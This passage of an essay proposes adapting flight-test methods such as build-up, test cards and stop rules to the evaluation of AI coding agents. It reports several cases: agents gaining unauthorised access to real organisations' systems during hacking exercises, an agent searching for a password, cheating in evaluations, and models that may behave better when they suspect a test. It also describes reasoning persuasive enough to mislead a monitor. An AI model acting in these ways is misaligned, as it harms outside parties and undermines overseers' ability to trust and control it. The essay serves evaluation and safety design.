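The team now has to find out why the agent looked for the password. If the task needed a file that the agent couldn't reach, the team fixes the task. If the agent could have finished without the password, its developers need to fix the agent. In both cases the team repeats the four-hour tasks before trying longer ones. It needs many more runs, because one attempt in 20 runs is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 25%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, the team needs 299 runs without an attempt, since 0.99²⁹⁹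 is just under 0.05.

The clean results at the earlier levels were also weaker evidence than they looked, because an agent that tries to cross a limit in 5% of its runs will complete 20 runs without an attempt 36% of the time.

A rule this strict may stop nearly every campaign. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its evaluations of AI models' hacking abilities. A workable card would distinguish shortcuts that only spoil the data, such as finding the answer to an exercise, from attempts to act outside the test. The team could discard a run in which the agent cheated and continue testing, but stop the campaign if the agent tried to act outside the test.

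### When the test boundary fails

Several evaluations in 2026 show what can happen when a team runs capable agents without adequate limits. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic describes four incidents in which its Claude models gained access to outside organisations' real systems during hacking exercises. According to the prompts, Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. None of the prompts specified which systems were part of the exercise.

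AISI had a similar incident, but it had opened the internet connection on purpose. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise in July 2026. In ten of them, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations, though AISI found no resulting harm. Staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier.

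A test-safety review of the kind that flight testers hold before a flight might have caught many of the failures behind these incidents:

| Failure | Check before the run | Would a review have caught it? |
|---|---|---|
| The connection was open when the team believed it was closed | Try to reach an outside address from inside the test | Almost certainly |
| The instructions set no clear limits on where the agent could act | Compare the instructions with the limits on the card | Very probably |
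| Errors in the task led the agent to believe it had no permitted solution | Have someone solve it by the intended route | Very probably |
| The team had accepted open internet access for weaker models and not reconsidered | Review the risk again for each more capable model | Perhaps |
| Nobody was watching the runs as they happened | Name a monitor with the power to stop a run | Very probably |
| The agents behaved much worse than anyone expected | Compare the behaviour with the prediction | No |

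A review might or might not have caught the problem of open internet access. AISI notes that its permissive settings were common practice in the field, so a reviewer from the same field might well have approved them. Better task design would not have been enough either, because some agents acted outside the exercise even when they had what they needed to solve it properly.

No review would have predicted the behaviour itself. Anthropic's pre-release tests had not indicated misbehaviour this severe, partly because they had never included a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of being real. AISI (2026), in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, concludes, as a flight tester would, that the test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. Javorsek's flowchart requires the same for any system whose outputs a team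 can't predict.

A rule to stop at the first unauthorised action would have worked much better for Claude Mythos 5 than for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35. At those rates, a team that ran each model 20 times would have a less than 1% chance of missing the behaviour in Mythos 5 but a 56% chance of missing it in GPT-5.6 Sol. The calculation assumes that the runs were independent, but they weren't entirely, because one agent left material online that later agents found and used.

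The stop rule also depends on live monitoring. Anthropic found one of its incidents in August 2026, about seven months after it happened, when staff came across a set of transcripts that an earlier search had missed. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that once AISI knew of its incident, it paused its riskiest hacking evaluations, tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs tests. It resumed most of its evaluation work about two months after the incident.

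These cases also show the risk of using an agent's written reasoning to find faults, the way an engineer uses a test pilot's comments. Anthropic first reported that Claude had attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated, as Claude had repeatedly stated in its reasoning. After closer study, the company concluded that Claude had tended to dismiss good evidence that the targets were real. A monitor that read the agent's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning was persuasive. Reviewers should therefore base their comments on what the agent did.

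### Objections to the transfer

Flight testers plan carefully partly because each flight is expensive and a mistake can kill the crew. A coding agent can attempt a task a thousand times overnight, and when it does so in a properly sealed copy, build-up is largely unnecessary. The team could run the two-day tasks on the first evening and lose only computing time. Build-up is still worthwhile for permissions and irreversible actions, because a thousand runs with the same open connection multiply the danger.

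Because software agents can be rerun easily, evaluators can also find out what an agent would have done if nobody had intervened, a problem that flight testers have never solved well. Anthropic restarted its models from points within the recorded incidents, sometimes after editing the evidence in front of them. One model had called off its attack on realising that the target was real, but it kept going in most of the restarts, so the good outcome had been partly luck. The coding team could restart runs from just before each intervention and count how many went wrong. Joslin's intervention scale requires this information but provides no good way to collect it.

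A harder objection is that an agent, unlike an F-16, may recognise a test and behave differently. When AISI ran an open-source agent in an isolated environment on its own research platform, the agent worked out the institute's name and one operator's identity despite the countermeasures. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident, newer Claude models took harmful actions less often than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. Training may have improved, or the newer models may have realised they were being evaluated.

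More realistic tests help somewhat. AISI simulated a coding agent's work inside an AI company, and models considered whether they were being tested much less often there than in an existing test framework. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. They found that Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where it said, if asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

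Envelope expansion gives an agent new permissions when it behaves well in tests. An agent that behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested could pass every test card and then misbehave with its new permissions. Neither test cards nor expert ratings solve this problem, so the team can only limit the damage, by keeping the monitor and the restrictions in place after testing ends.

Versions change so quickly that a test campaign may be out of date before it finishes. O'Brien advises holding the system fixed during a test and repeating the test after each update, since small changes can have noticeable effects. Repeating everything would be slow, but a small sample may be enough to show whether anything has changed. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applied a statistical method from educational testing to 192 language models. For several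 safety benchmarks, about ten well-chosen questions were enough to recover the full score at 1% to 3% of the cost. The method could also detect that a provider had swapped one model for another. The benchmarks consist of questions rather than long tasks, so the saving may be smaller for agents. If a sample did show a change, the coding team would go back to the last level at which the new version matched the old results.

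Expert time is scarce, and the campaign uses a fair amount of it. If each supervised run takes two hours and the comments another half hour, three reviewers spend 7.5 hours on a card, or 90 hours on 12 cards. That is reasonable for an agent that will handle a company's billing, but too much to repeat after every update. El Filali and Bedar recommend using experts mainly to calibrate cheaper methods. In the example, once one reviewer had noticed the changes to the tax calculation, an automated test could check for them in every later run. O'Brien would use model judges for simple questions with one right answer and a jury of experts for work that needs judgment.

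The last objection is that no physical law limits what software does or slows it down enough for a supervisor to react. The team can impose restrictions instead. An agent without a network connection can't send an email, and one without the password can't change the shared code. These restrictions are weaker than a metal stop on an aircraft's elevator, because one wrong setting can remove them without anyone noticing. They also can't contain a fault in the agent's repair once a programmer copies that repair from the sealed copy into the live service.

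### The missing comparison

O'Connor cites no study comparing flight-test methods with ordinary agent evaluations, and no well-known study makes that comparison. The evidence from language models concerns separate parts of the method. Kelly and colleagues give a reason to test variants, and the 2026 incidents give good reasons to check limits before a run. Neither shows that a team would find more faults with test cards and supervision ratings than with an ordinary test suite on the same budget.

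A fairly inexpensive experiment could test whether test cards and supervision ratings improve evaluations of coding agents. Researchers would plant faults in several versions of an agent, such as a habit of changing unrelated files or of looking for passwords after a long failure, and leave other versions unchanged. They would then divide evaluation teams into four groups and give every team the same time and computing power. One group would use only an ordinary test suite, the second would add test cards, the third would add supervision ratings, and the fourth would add both. The researchers would count the planted faults each team found and the sound versions it wrongly rejected, then compare the groups to see whether the test cards or the ratings had made the difference.
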